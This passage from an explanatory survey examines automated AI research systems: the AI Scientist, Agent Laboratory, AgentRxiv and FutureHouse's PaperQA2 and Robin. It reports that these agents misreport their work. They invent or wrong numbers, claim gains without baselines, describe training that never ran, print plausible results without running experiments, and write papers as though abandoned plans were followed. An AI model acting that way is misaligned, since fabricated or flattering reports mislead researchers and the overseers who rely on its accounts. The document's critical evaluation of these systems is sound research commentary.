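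The system labelled all 12 ideas as novel, including micro-batching, an established technique for processing training data in small portions, and e-fold cross-validation, a seed idea that Beel and colleagues knew had already been published. Papers using that exact name were available on Semantic Scholar, but the system didn't recognise the overlap or cite them in its manuscript. Beel and colleagues blame its reliance on keyword matching. They acknowledge that some of the ideas may have been new to recommender systems. In earlier trials, the system had occasionally rejected an idea.

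Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors that Aider could not fix, and it often cycled through the same faulty versions. Aider's first round of edits lengthened the template by only 8% on average, and later rounds added much less. Some of the experiments that ran were also wrong, including one on e-fold cross-validation. Cross-validation estimates an algorithm's performance by dividing the data into parts, called folds, and testing on each in turn. The e-fold version is meant to save energy by using fewer folds. The system planned to compare two, three, four and five folds, but its code used two every time.

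It also did not run ordinary cross-validation for comparison, yet reported that the new method performed better. Beel and colleagues point out that the method can save energy but cannot improve performance. The scaffold may have contributed to the missing comparison. Its prompt to Aider states that baseline results are already available and the baseline need not be rerun, which is appropriate only if the template's baseline is the right one.

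Each of the seven experiments that ran led to a manuscript. Four manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers, and four had structural faults such as missing figures or the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The median number of references was five. One manuscript presented an algorithm as energy-efficient because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use had risen. Beel and colleagues compared the quality of the manuscripts to that of work by an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline.

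They were nonetheless impressed by the low cost. Access to GPT-4o cost $42 for the run, or $6 per manuscript. The run also took 25 hours of human work, about 3.5 per manuscript, not counting installation. Writing the template took 15 of those hours, so further papers from the same template would need less labour.

This was a small test with one dataset, one template and one model, GPT-4o, which had completed fewer papers than the other three models in the builders' own runs. Even so, Beel and colleagues had a higher completion rate than the builders did with GPT-4o, getting seven manuscripts from 12 ideas compared with 43 from 154. More seriously, they found that several completed manuscripts reported false results, which cannot be detected from the number of papers or the cost per paper.

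### Tree search in the second version

The builders had also found the original system's experiments short-sighted, since it kept building on its latest change. The second version instead explores a tree of alternatives. It begins with a research proposal that doesn't depend on existing code. The prompt requires the model to search the literature at least once before settling on an idea. The model then writes the first experimental script from scratch.

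Each node in the tree is one attempt at an experiment. It holds the plan, the script, any error message, the running time, the measured results, a critique of the code, the plotting script and its figures, comments on those figures, and a status of "buggy" or "non-buggy". In the configuration described in *Nature*, the search works as follows:

1. Choose several nodes to extend. With a preset probability *p*, choose a buggy node. Otherwise, choose the non-buggy node that GPT-4o judges most promising from its results, training behaviour and plots.
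2. Have Claude Sonnet 4 write a plan and a complete script for a child of each chosen node. The child of a buggy node tries to repair it, while the child of a non-buggy node tries to improve the experiment.
3. Run the new scripts in parallel, with a limit of one hour each.
4. If a script fails, save the error message and mark the node buggy.
5. If a script succeeds, plot its results and show the plots to GPT-4o. If GPT-4o finds a fault, such as a missing legend or a misleading graph, save its comments and mark the node buggy. Otherwise, mark the node non-buggy.
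6. Repeat until the current stage ends. A language model then selects the best node, which becomes the root of the next stage's tree.

The method adapts AIDE, a coding agent for machine-learning engineering that gives each node a numerical score, such as its accuracy on held-out data. A research project often has no single number to maximise, so the AI Scientist uses a language model to compare the nodes.

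The search has four stages, each with a maximum number of nodes. The table gives the limits for the workshop papers described below and for later experiments that compared different models. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as how strongly the network adjusts to each error.

| Stage | Purpose | Stopping rule | Nodes, workshop papers | Nodes, later experiments |
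|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build a simple working version | A version runs successfully | 21 | 16 or 20 |
| 2 | Tune the hyperparameters | Training results level off and the code works on at least two datasets | 12 | 16 or 20 |
| 3 | Carry out the main experiments | The budget runs out | 12 | 16 |
| 4 | Run ablations | The budget runs out | 12 | 16 |

The supplement to the *Nature* paper gives a different rule, under which stage 2 ends when the code beats the baseline on measures the model chose at the start. In stage 3, the system also suggests more complex experiments if the current ones finish well within the time allowed. At the end of each stage, it repeats the selected experiment with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) and calculates the mean and standard deviation of the results.

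The developers chose a model for each job after small trials. OpenAI's o3 generates ideas and critiques code, Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, GPT-4o inspects figures and compares nodes, and o4-mini reviews the finished paper. A reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 writes the manuscript in one pass and then revises it. An earlier set of models produced the workshop papers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the code and GPT-4o giving feedback. A complete run takes from several hours to about 15 hours.

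### A small tree traced by hand

The tree below is invented, but its topic and several of its steps come from a real run that Yamada and colleagues published. If most of the threes in a set of handwritten digits are red, a network may learn to recognise the colour instead of the shape, because colour is easier to learn. The research idea is to slow down the parts of the network that learn fastest, so that it also has to use other features.

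| Node | Parent | Stage | What the script does | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 1 | Tests the idea on coloured digits | Crashes during training | Buggy |
| B | None | 1 | Tests the idea with different code | Runs, but a plot has no legend | Buggy |
| C | A | 1 | Repairs the crash | Runs, and the plots pass | Non-buggy |
| D | B | 1 | Adds the legend | Runs, and the plots pass | Non-buggy |
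| E | C | 2 | Slows learning slightly; adds photographs of faces | Runs, with little benefit | Non-buggy |
| F | C | 2 | Slows learning strongly; adds the same photographs | Runs, with a clear benefit | Non-buggy |
| G | F | 3 | Adds photographs of birds | Crashes while loading the data | Buggy |
| H | F | 3 | Balances the colours in the digit data | Runs, and the plots pass | Non-buggy |
| I | G | 3 | Repairs the loading error | Runs, and the plots pass | Non-buggy |
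| J | I | 4 | Applies the slowdown from the start, without a delay | Runs, but accuracy falls | Non-buggy |

A and B both fail, so the system has to repair them. C and D both work, which ends stage 1. The evaluator picks C because its plots show the effect of colour more clearly. In stage 2, E and F use different strengths of the slowdown on two datasets. Training levels off, and F becomes the root for stage 3.

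Suppose that stage 3 has a budget of three nodes. After G and H, one remains. In the workshop runs, *p* was 1, so the system would repair G and produce I, as in the table. In the later experiments, *p* was 0.2, so the system would have only a 20% chance of repairing G. Otherwise, it would develop whichever working node GPT-4o preferred, and the bird photographs might never enter the paper. A higher *p* lets the system repair more failed experiments but leaves less of the budget for improving those that work. The builders also limited consecutive repairs to three in the workshop runs and four in the later experiments, so that one persistent error could not use up the whole budget.

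In stage 4, J is an ablation that removes the delay before the slowdown begins. Accuracy falls, which suggests that the delay was useful.

A non-buggy label means a script ran and its plots looked acceptable. A script that tests the wrong hypothesis or measures performance on the wrong data can still receive the label. The code critique may catch such an error, but under the published rules it does not determine a node's status.

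### The ICLR 2025 workshop test

The builders submitted three of the second version's papers to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, to see how human referees would judge them. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited papers on disappointing or negative results in deep learning. Workshops usually publish preliminary work and are easier to get into than the conference itself. This one accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference that year.

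The builders obtained approval from the conference leadership, the workshop organisers and an ethics board. The organisers told reviewers that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and reviewers could decline to review them. The three manuscripts were among 43 submissions. The builders had agreed beforehand to withdraw any of the three that were accepted, because researchers had not yet settled how to disclose and judge fully automated work.

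One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, an average of 6.33, which placed it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance.

People did not edit the code, results or text, but they selected what went forward at each stage. The supplement to the *Nature* paper gives these numbers:

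| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Experimental attempts | Manuscripts written | Workshop result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularisation | 25, shared with the paper below | 8 | 24 | Above the acceptance threshold |
| Label noise | 25, shared with the paper above | 6 | 7 | Below the threshold |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below the threshold |

The builders chose ideas that suited the workshop and that they thought the models could carry out. They discarded attempts whose code failed or did not match the hypothesis, then checked the manuscripts for missing citations, broken figures and excess length. For pest detection, they also changed the prompt to ask for practical applications and picked an idea that matched a dataset they had found. (The 2025 preprint gives lower counts for the ideas, about 20 in each of two batches.)

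Yamada and colleagues argue that this selection only saved money, because the system would have written the same three papers without it. That is correct about who wrote the papers, but people chose which three of the system's 37 manuscripts on these topics the referees would see. The result therefore shows that the system can produce a paper of workshop standard, but not how often it does so or whether it can recognise one. The builders say in the preprint that they set out to answer only whether it can produce one.

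The successful paper studied compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a network that has learned to evaluate short sums should be able to evaluate longer ones made from the same operations. The AI Scientist added a penalty for large changes in the network's internal representation from one symbol to the next. On artificial arithmetic problems, this did not significantly improve performance and sometimes made it worse. The original proposal had also included machine translation and other language tasks, but the paper tested only the arithmetic.

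The builders inspected the code and found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, because the script had generated both sets at random without checking for duplicates. A network can get duplicated examples right by memorizing them, so the test was a poor measure of how well the network handled new combinations. The paper's negative conclusion is therefore uncertain.

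The paper also described the penalty unclearly. The code applied it to the embeddings, the numerical representations of individual input symbols, but readers could easily think it applied to the hidden state, the network's running memory of the sequence. One reviewer made this mistake when summarizing the paper, gave it a 7 and reported high confidence. Another gave it a 6 but said they had quite likely not understood central parts. Neither reviewer mentioned the duplicated data, which would have been hard to detect without the code. Workshop reviewers mainly judge whether a paper is interesting, clear and plausible, and they seldom rerun the experiments.

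In their own review, the builders rated the successful paper a borderline acceptance for the workshop and judged that none of the three papers met the standard of the main ICLR conference. They also noted that the successful paper credited a textbook with inventing the type of network it used, and that one of its graphs contradicted its text.

### What the second version fixed

The test by Beel and colleagues and the workshop test are not directly comparable. Beel and colleagues examined every manuscript from the older system, including its code, while the workshop referees read three selected manuscripts from the newer one. But the newer system's design shows which of the earlier faults its builders tried to fix.

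Users no longer have to write a template, a task that took Baumgart 15 hours. The system writes its own code and can download datasets from Hugging Face, a public repository. The builders still had to find and prepare some data themselves, as they did for the paper on pest detection.

The tree also makes it easier for the system to recover from coding errors. The original could try to repair a failed experiment only four times along a single line, whereas its successor can return to an earlier node or develop another branch. In the builders' experiments, larger trees led to higher scores from the automated reviewer. Repeating runs with different seeds addresses another complaint from Beel and colleagues, that the manuscripts reported no measure of uncertainty. Requiring tests on two datasets makes a result less likely to depend on just one of them.

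The novelty check changed less. Searching while developing an idea lets the model revise it in response to what it finds, but the check still depends on the model writing good queries for Semantic Scholar and recognising the same idea under another name. Yamada and colleagues report that the system often produces very similar ideas in different runs.

GPT-4o checks the figures, which addresses the missing and repeated ones that Beel and colleagues found, but the builders still had to reject manuscripts with these faults before the workshop. Incorrect citations are also still common.

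The second version did not solve the most important problem, judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion. In Beel and colleagues' test, the system compared folds without changing their number. In the workshop paper, it tested generalisation largely on examples the network had been trained on. Both programs ran without errors, so better debugging would not have helped. The builders advise readers to treat the papers' findings as hints of ideas that may be worth following up, rather than take them at face value.

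## Dividing the work among roles, with people at the checkpoints: Agent Laboratory

The builders of the AI Scientist selected ideas and manuscripts but left the work in between to the system. Agent Laboratory, which researchers at the chip maker AMD and Johns Hopkins University released in January 2025, starts from a human research idea and lets people intervene after every stage. Its scaffold divides the work among agents with academic job titles. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents the system as a research assistant that returns code and a written report. The report is meant to help researchers understand the results and write their own papers.

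### One model under several job titles

A project has three phases. In the literature review, an agent called the PhD student searches a public preprint server, reads promising papers and saves summaries of the relevant ones. In the experimentation phase, the student agrees on a plan with the postdoc agent and prepares data with the machine-learning engineer agent. A module called mle-solver then writes and runs the experiments, and the student and postdoc discuss the results. In the last phase, the student and the professor agent write the report with a second module, paper-solver.

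In the main tests, one general model filled all these roles. Each prompt opens with a sentence such as "You are a computer science PhD student at a top university." The scaffold then adds instructions for the current stage, a list of permitted commands, the results of earlier stages and a history of recent steps. The permitted commands separate the roles more clearly than the job titles do. During planning, for example, the student and postdoc can both send messages, but only the postdoc can submit the plan and end the discussion. During data preparation, the engineer can run code and search for datasets, while the student submits the final version.

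Agent Laboratory prompts its student and postdoc agents to find an exciting interpretation of the results that could make a compelling paper. This encourages the model to overstate weak results, which could distort the research.

### How the two solvers improve code and text

With the default settings, mle-solver goes through three rounds of changes to the experimental code:

1. The model writes a program from the plan. In later rounds, it either rewrites the whole program or replaces selected lines.
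2. The scaffold runs the program for up to ten minutes. If it fails, the model receives the error and has two attempts to repair it. A version that still fails does not replace the existing code.
3. The same model, now prompted as a professor, reads the plan, the code and the output. It gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well the program followed the plan and produced the proper output.
4. The scaffold keeps the two highest-scoring programs.
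5. The model writes suggestions for improving the code, which guide the next change.

The score is therefore the model's rating of its own work. The builders also tested mle-solver on ten tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, using measured performance on held-out data as the score. It earned four medals, compared with two each for the coding agents AIDE and OpenHands. But the agents did not all use the same model, and mle-solver's input included knowledge distilled from Kaggle notebooks, so the test does not isolate the loop's contribution.

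The other module, paper-solver, outlines eight standard sections and fills them in one at a time. The model then edits selected lines, and the scaffold accepts an edit only if the document still compiles. An automated reviewer adapted from the AI Scientist scores each version, and the scaffold keeps the best. After five rounds, three reviewer agents comment on the report. The student agent then decides whether to finish or return to an earlier stage, such as planning.

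### Human and automated scores for the same papers

The builders gave the system five research questions, including whether language models show human-like cognitive biases. They ran it on each question once with each of three OpenAI models, without human feedback, which produced 15 papers. Ten volunteer PhD students each rated three papers, so each paper received two ratings on average.

| Model | Experiment quality, out of 5 | Report quality, out of 5 | Usefulness, out of 5 | Overall, human, out of 10 | Overall, automated, out of 10 | Cost per paper | Time per paper |
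|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 6.2 | $2.33 | 19 minutes |
| o1-mini | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 6.0 | $7.51 | 60 minutes |
| o1-preview | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 5.9 | $13.10 | 103 minutes |

Schmidgall and colleagues conclude that o1-preview gives the best research outcomes. It had the highest overall human score, but o1-mini did better on experiments, and the differences are small given how few ratings there were. The high usefulness scores are also easy to misread, because raters were judging a tool that could generate such a report, not the report itself.

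The automated reviewer gave the papers an average of 6.1, while the students gave them 3.8. Accepted papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, averaged about 5.9 in 2024, so the work seems good enough by the automated score but not by the students' score. The automated reviewer also ranked the three models in the opposite order from the students. It scored the papers higher on every criterion, including clarity (3.6 out of 4, against 2.4 from the students) and soundness (2.9 against 1.9).

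Part of the gap probably comes from paper-solver's design. It had already used an automated reviewer to choose between drafts, so it favoured text that such a reviewer scores highly, whether or not the research was sound. One paper written with GPT-4o described tuning and 50 rounds of training that never took place.

The system's advertised 84% saving over earlier systems also depends on the choice of model. That figure compares $2.33 per paper with GPT-4o, the model with the lowest human scores, to about $15 for the AI Scientist. With o1-preview, the saving is about 13%. Beel and colleagues had paid well under $15 per manuscript for the AI Scientist. In Agent Laboratory, report writing accounted for nearly three-quarters of the cost with both GPT-4o and o1-preview. Running the experiments cost $0.18 per paper with GPT-4o.

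### What people add at the checkpoints

In co-pilot mode, which adds human feedback, the system stops after each stage. The researcher can let it continue or have it repeat the stage with written advice, such as to include a missing paper. The developers asked researchers to produce one paper on a topic of their own and another on one of the five set questions, mostly with o1-mini as the model.

Outside readers gave the co-pilot papers, which were written with human feedback, an average of 4.38 out of 10, compared with 3.8 for the papers written without it. Quality rose by 0.75 points out of 4 and soundness by 0.48, but significance and contribution hardly changed. Human feedback seems to have made the work more careful but not more important. This is weak evidence, since half the co-pilot papers were on different topics. The averages for each topic all fall on quarter points, which suggests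 that only about four researchers took part. The preprint's abstract says that feedback "significantly" improved quality, but the peer-reviewed abstract omits that word.

The researchers themselves were less satisfied, rating the quality of their experiments at 2.38 out of 5, while readers had given 3.2 to the o1-mini papers written without feedback. The builders attribute this to how hard it was to get the agents to do exactly what the researchers had in mind. A researcher with a definite plan notices departures from it that an outside reader cannot see.

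### Laboratories that read each other's papers

Agent Laboratory normally starts each project without the results of its earlier ones. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) added a shared server where agents upload their papers and search for other agents' papers. They also gave the agents a broad direction instead of a person's research idea. The agents were to improve accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, through better prompting. They ran on o3-mini and tested their techniques on a smaller model, GPT-4o mini.

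One laboratory wrote 40 papers, with its agents reading five earlier agent papers before each new project. Its best technique raised accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2%, whereas accuracy levelled off at about 73.8% when the agents could not read earlier agent papers. Access to past work appears to have helped, although the laboratory was reading only its own papers, so this comparison does not test collaboration between laboratories.

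Three laboratories sharing papers reached 79.8%, 1.6 points more than one laboratory working alone. They wrote 120 papers and cost $280 instead of $92. With 500 problems, the standard error of a score near 78% is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 500), or about 1.9 percentage points, so the gain could be due to chance. Both scores are also the best of many attempts on the same problems, which tends to exaggerate the improvement.

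Tests on other questions provide better evidence that the single laboratory had found something useful. The laboratory's best technique, Simultaneous Divergence Averaging, raised GPT-4o mini's score from 63.1% to 70.8% on the general test MMLU-Pro and from 74.9% to 81.6% on medical exam questions. Across five models, however, it slightly lowered the average score on GPQA. The technique combines several lines of reasoning using the model's confidence, so it uses more computation than the simple prompts it was compared with. Schmidgall and Moor describe the agents' better discoveries as mainly variations on existing methods.

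Although the agents worked without human advice, people also had to check every reported accuracy against the code and its output before the results could be published. The repair step sometimes deleted the central part of a method to remove an error, and some programs printed plausible results without running the experiment. A large share of the experiments failed completely, with accuracy near zero.

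### When the agent chooses the question

AgentRxiv still gave the agents a target that a program could measure. Fujimura removed this too, and left the choice of question to an agent working within a broad area, new technology applied to societal problems. His four agents differ in more than their prompts:

| Role | Model | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Management agent | Claude Opus 5.5 | Starts and resumes the work and passes on the review, without giving research advice |
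| Research agent | GPT-6.1 Sol | Chooses the question, runs the study and writes the paper |
| Critic | GPT-6 Astra | Comments once on the five leading questions, without seeing their scores |
| Reviewer | Claude Opus 5.5 | Reruns the study from its records and reviews the first draft |

When no human supplies an idea, much of the work is finding a question worth asking. In each run, the research agent spent 33 to 72 minutes on this and wrote at least 15 candidate questions. It checked, for example, whether public data could settle the question and whether the answer already followed from a definition. The five runs produced 77 candidates across nine fields, including some that were similar to each other. Four of the five chosen studies used the same kind of data, numerical summaries of satellite images. Fujimura suggests that the requirement for recent technology with public data pushed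 the agent towards a few well-documented resources.

The critic never changed the agent's choice of question, but it changed the comparison or measurement in every run. The reviewer reproduced the numbers in all five drafts and mostly found faults in how the drafts interpreted them. In one study, the agent tested whether satellite data helped match wetlands with similar flooding patterns. As a control, it shuffled the satellite data, and the shuffled data changed the results as much as the real data did. The draft's abstract still presented the change as a benefit of the satellite data, which broke a rule the agent had written before seeing the results. After the review, the agent rewrote the paper to say that the study had not established a benefit.

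All five runs produced a finished paper without human research advice. Two other models reviewed the final versions and gave average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. They rated novelty and generality low, and 19 of 20 reviews judged that the study's design made the main answer partly predictable. No people have rated the papers yet, and the gap between human and automated scores for Agent Laboratory is a reason not to rely on these figures. Fujimura did not repeat the runs without the critic or reviewer, so the effect of those two roles on quality is unknown.

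### Separate roles or more computation

A system with several agents calls its model many times, and extra calls can improve results even without any division of labour. The evaluation of Agent Laboratory varied the model and the amount of human feedback, but did not compare its specialised agents with a single agent given the same budget. Evidence on whether dividing the work helps beyond the extra calls comes mainly from shorter tasks with known answers.

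Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies of multi-agent systems. He argues that a system must beat a non-communicating alternative that uses at least as many resources before researchers can conclude that communication between agents helps. Many studies instead compare the system with a single answer from one model. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where the multi-agent system beat a single answer, it had no advantage once the alternative could sample several answers.

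He illustrates the problem with results from Choi and colleagues, who had five agents debate their answers. Accuracy averaged 67.0% for a single answer, 71.5% for the debate and 74.7% for a majority vote over five answers without debate. The apparent gain from debate splits into two parts:

p_debate − p_single = (p_vote − p_single) + (p_debate − p_vote)

Here *p* is accuracy. In percentage points, calculated before rounding, this is 4.5 = 7.6 − 3.1. Sampling five answers raised accuracy by 7.6 points, and the debate then lowered it by 3.1.

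One explanation is that agents with the same model and the same material have no new information to give each other. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), Tran and Kiela make the related argument that a summary passed between agents cannot contain more information about the answer than the text it summarizes, and may contain less. They found that, with equal reasoning budgets, single agents matched or outperformed multi-agent systems on questions that require several linked facts.

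*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tests an arrangement closer to Agent Laboratory's, in which every role uses the same model. One agent played the roles in turn within a single conversation. It performed about as well as separate agents on seven benchmarks and cost less, because the model could reuse its calculations for text it had already processed. The single agent still followed the same stages, so the result suggests that a planning stage can be worthwhile without a separate postdoc agent to run it.

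The result applies less well to Fujimura's system, which uses different models and hides the research agent's scores from the critic. A single conversation could not hide those scores. Research reports also cannot be combined by majority vote. A fair test of Agent Laboratory would spend the same budget on several independent single-agent projects, then use one more model call to choose among the reports or combine them.

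Longer tasks may favour separate agents. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a proof that their relative advantage grows with the length and breadth of a task. It also describes a system that completed a million-step task without error by using a separate model call for each step. Dividing a task reduces how much text the model must handle at once, which matters in research because the source material can be long. In Agent Laboratory, the papers retrieved for the literature review sometimes exceeded the model's context limit.

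But each handover can also introduce errors. In the AgentRxiv experiments, some plans called for varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, on models that did not allow it. The coding stage removed the setting to make the program run and had no way to send the plan back for correction. The agents then wrote the paper as though they had followed the original plan.

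## Reading papers and analysing data: the FutureHouse agents

Agent Laboratory's literature review sometimes retrieved more text than the model could process. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, started with this kind of problem and built PaperQA2, an agent that searches the scientific literature. It then combined PaperQA2 with a data-analysis agent in a system called Robin. In November 2025 its commercial spin-off, Edison Scientific, released Kosmos, which uses about 200 agent rollouts to pursue one research objective. FutureHouse has also trained its own models, including ether0 for chemistry, but PaperQA2 and Robin run on general models from other companies.

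### Finding and citing passages with PaperQA2

A language model that answers a scientific question from memory may invent facts and references. Retrieval-augmented generation reduces this risk by finding relevant passages first and adding them to the model's prompt. In the simplest version, the software searches once and the model answers from whatever comes back. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, instead gave a model four tools and let it choose when to use each one:

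1. **Paper Search.** The model turns the question into keywords. The software fetches candidate papers, converts them to plain text and cuts them into chunks.
2. **Gather Evidence.** The software represents the question and each chunk as lists of numbers, compares them, and keeps the 30 chunks closest in meaning to the question. A language model then summarises each chunk with the question in view and scores its relevance.
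3. **Citation Traversal.** The software adds papers that cite, or appear in the references of, the papers with relevant chunks.
4. **Generate Answer.** The model receives the highest-scoring summaries and writes an answer with citations, or replies that it has too little information.

The summaries in the second step let the agent examine far more text than would fit in one prompt. When the builders removed them and passed the raw chunks to the final step, accuracy fell significantly. The summaries helped only if a capable model wrote them. When GPT-3.5 Turbo or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 wrote them, accuracy was lower than with no summaries. Yao and colleagues had found the same problem when the smaller PaLM models used the ReAct format.

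The agent was also significantly more accurate when the model chose its next step than when it had to search, gather evidence and answer in a fixed order. Skarlinski and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent's ability to change its keywords after a poor search. It did not need to do so often, averaging 1.26 searches per question in the most accurate runs.

To compare PaperQA2 with people, its builders wrote LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in recent papers. Each answer appears in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the literature. The human participants had a PhD in biology or a related science, or were working towards one. They had about a week, could use any online tool, and received $3 to $12 per question depending on their performance.

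The builders measured precision, the share of correct answers among the questions a participant chose to answer, and accuracy, the share of correct answers among all questions. PaperQA2 had a precision of 85.2%, compared with 73.8% for the human participants. Its accuracy was 66.0% and theirs was 67.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The measures give different results because accuracy equals precision multiplied by the share of questions answered. PaperQA2 declined about 22% of the questions. Dividing the experts' accuracy by their precision suggests that they declined only about 8%. Their payment encouraged them to get as many answers right as possible, so they may have had reason to guess, which lowers precision. PaperQA2 was therefore better at declining questions it could not answer, but it did not find more answers than the experts. In the company's announcement,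 *PaperQA2*, Rodriques (2024) nevertheless claimed "higher accuracy" than PhD-level biologists.

The builders also used PaperQA2 to write encyclopaedia articles about 240 human genes. Each article cost $4.48 on average and took about eight minutes. Experts graded statements from these articles and from the matching Wikipedia pages without knowing where each statement came from. The cited sources supported 86.1% of the cited statements in the generated articles and 71.2% of those in Wikipedia. This is good evidence of careful citation, but it does not measure whether an article included the most important facts about its gene.

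Finding disagreements in the literature was harder. In 93 randomly chosen biology papers, PaperQA2 flagged an average of 2.34 claims per paper that other work seemed to contradict. Experts agreed with 70% of these contradictions.

### From the name of a disease to a drug: Robin

Robin (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is a system of three agents that uses this kind of literature search to decide which experiments to run, then interprets the results. Crow writes short literature reports and Falcon writes long ones; both are versions of PaperQA2. Finch analyses data in a ReAct-style loop with two tools, one for editing and running code in a notebook and one for submitting its conclusion. OpenAI's o4-mini combines the literature and writes the hypotheses, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks them.

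Robin's builders entered the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration (AMD), which destroys the centre of the retina and is a leading cause of blindness. Robin wrote general questions about the disease, and Crow answered them from 151 papers. Robin used the answers to propose ten possible causes. For each cause, Crow wrote a report on a laboratory test that could show whether a drug acted on it.

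Claude compared the reports in pairs, and the top-ranked one was about the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells behind the eye's light-sensing cells. One of its functions is to swallow and digest the fragments those cells shed. This process, called phagocytosis, weakens with age and is more impaired in people with AMD, so Robin looked for drugs that would strengthen it. After Crow reviewed about 400 more papers, Robin listed 30 existing drugs, and Falcon wrote a detailed report on each.

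Claude then judged a tournament between the drugs, much as Gemini does in Co-Scientist. Thirty drugs make 435 possible pairs, of which Robin compared 300 chosen at random. It converted the results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which gives each drug *i* a strength sᵢ such that

P(*i* beats *j*) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

If drug A has a strength of 3 and drug B has a strength of 1, A should win three matches out of four. The Elo formula has the same form on a logarithmic scale. But Robin estimates all the strengths together instead of match by match, so the order of the matches doesn't affect the result.

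Robin's builders also tried to make the judge, Claude, agree with scientists. They had experts compare pairs of drugs, then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write Claude's prompt from the results. On average, 7.25 of Claude's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, compared with about 3.3 if ten were picked at random from the 30. When the same pair came up again, Claude chose the same drug 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts, but this consistency doesn't show that its choices were right.

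People then took over, choosing the top five candidates (four single drugs and one combination) and adding them to a laboratory line of human RPE cells. An hour later they added beads that glow in the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has taken in. After three more hours, they measured the glow of individual cells by flow cytometry, which passes cells one at a time through a laser beam.

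Finch received the measurements and wrote code to exclude debris, clumps and dead cells before comparing the treatments. Analysts differ in how they make these exclusions, and Finch's own choices varied between runs, so Robin can run Finch ten times on the same data and combine the conclusions. The analysis showed that Y-27632, a compound that blocks the enzyme Rho kinase (ROCK), increased phagocytosis. ROCK helps control a cell's internal skeleton.

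Based on this result, Robin recommended sequencing the RNA of cells treated with Y-27632 to see which genes had become more or less active. It also proposed a second round of drugs, and people tested ten of them. The best performer was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

The table separates the software's work from the people's.

| Step | What Robin did | What people did |
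|---|---|---|
| Disease | Nothing | Chose dry AMD |
| Laboratory test | Ranked ten causes and proposed testing phagocytosis | Replaced the suggested retinal fragments with beads, which were easier to obtain |
| First drugs | Ranked 30 candidates | Tested the top five, using doses from the literature |
| Experiments | Wrote outlines | Worked out the details and did all the laboratory work |
| Flow cytometry | Analysed the data | Wrote the prompt and repeated the analysis themselves |
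| RNA sequencing | Proposed it and identified the affected genes | Prepared the samples and matched the sequences to the human genome |
| Second drugs | Proposed new candidates | Tested ten |
| End of the project | Nothing | Decided when a candidate was good enough |

FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), describes the intellectual framework as entirely AI-driven. This is fair for the choice of target and drugs, but it understates the human role in the analysis, since Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Finch relies heavily on prompts written by specialists.

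Robin began as an agent, but it almost always called its tools in the same order, so its builders rewrote it as a fixed pipeline, which was more stable and easier to use. PaperQA2, by contrast, had lost accuracy when its builders fixed the order of its steps. This is probably because a failed literature search has to be repeated with new keywords, while a drug project goes from literature to candidates to experiment whatever the literature contains.

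### The laboratory evidence for ripasudil

By Finch's analysis, ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold compared with untreated cells. A human analysis of the same data put the increase at 1.75-fold. The human analyst also subtracted background light, but this correction was minimal and does not explain the gap. The human analysis confirmed that the drug had an effect, but not the size of the effect Finch reported, although Clinical Laboratory International wrote that human analysts had confirmed Finch's conclusions.

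It is also uncertain whether ripasudil works better than Y-27632, because the researchers tested ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at only 20. Ghareeb and colleagues note that a definitive comparison would require more doses and longer exposure. They nevertheless present ripasudil's better result as a sign that Robin improves its hypotheses from one round to the next, although the fivefold difference in concentration could also explain it.

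The test measured how well cells took up beads, which is only indirect evidence of how well RPE cells clear retinal fragments in the eye. The RNA experiment found a threefold increase in the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells, in cells treated with Y-27632. The preprint's abstract presents this as an explanation of how ripasudil works. The two drugs block the same enzyme, so ripasudil may have the same effect, but the experiment did not test this.

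In an update to their announcement, Rodriques and colleagues report that the 2026 *Nature* paper on Robin adds validation in primary human RPE cells, which resemble the tissue in the eye more closely than a laboratory cell line. The paper also describes a second candidate, KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the cells' daily rhythm and has not yet been used in humans. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, notes that the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. The evidence supports an effect on cells in a dish, but whether ripasudil slows the loss of sight is unknown.

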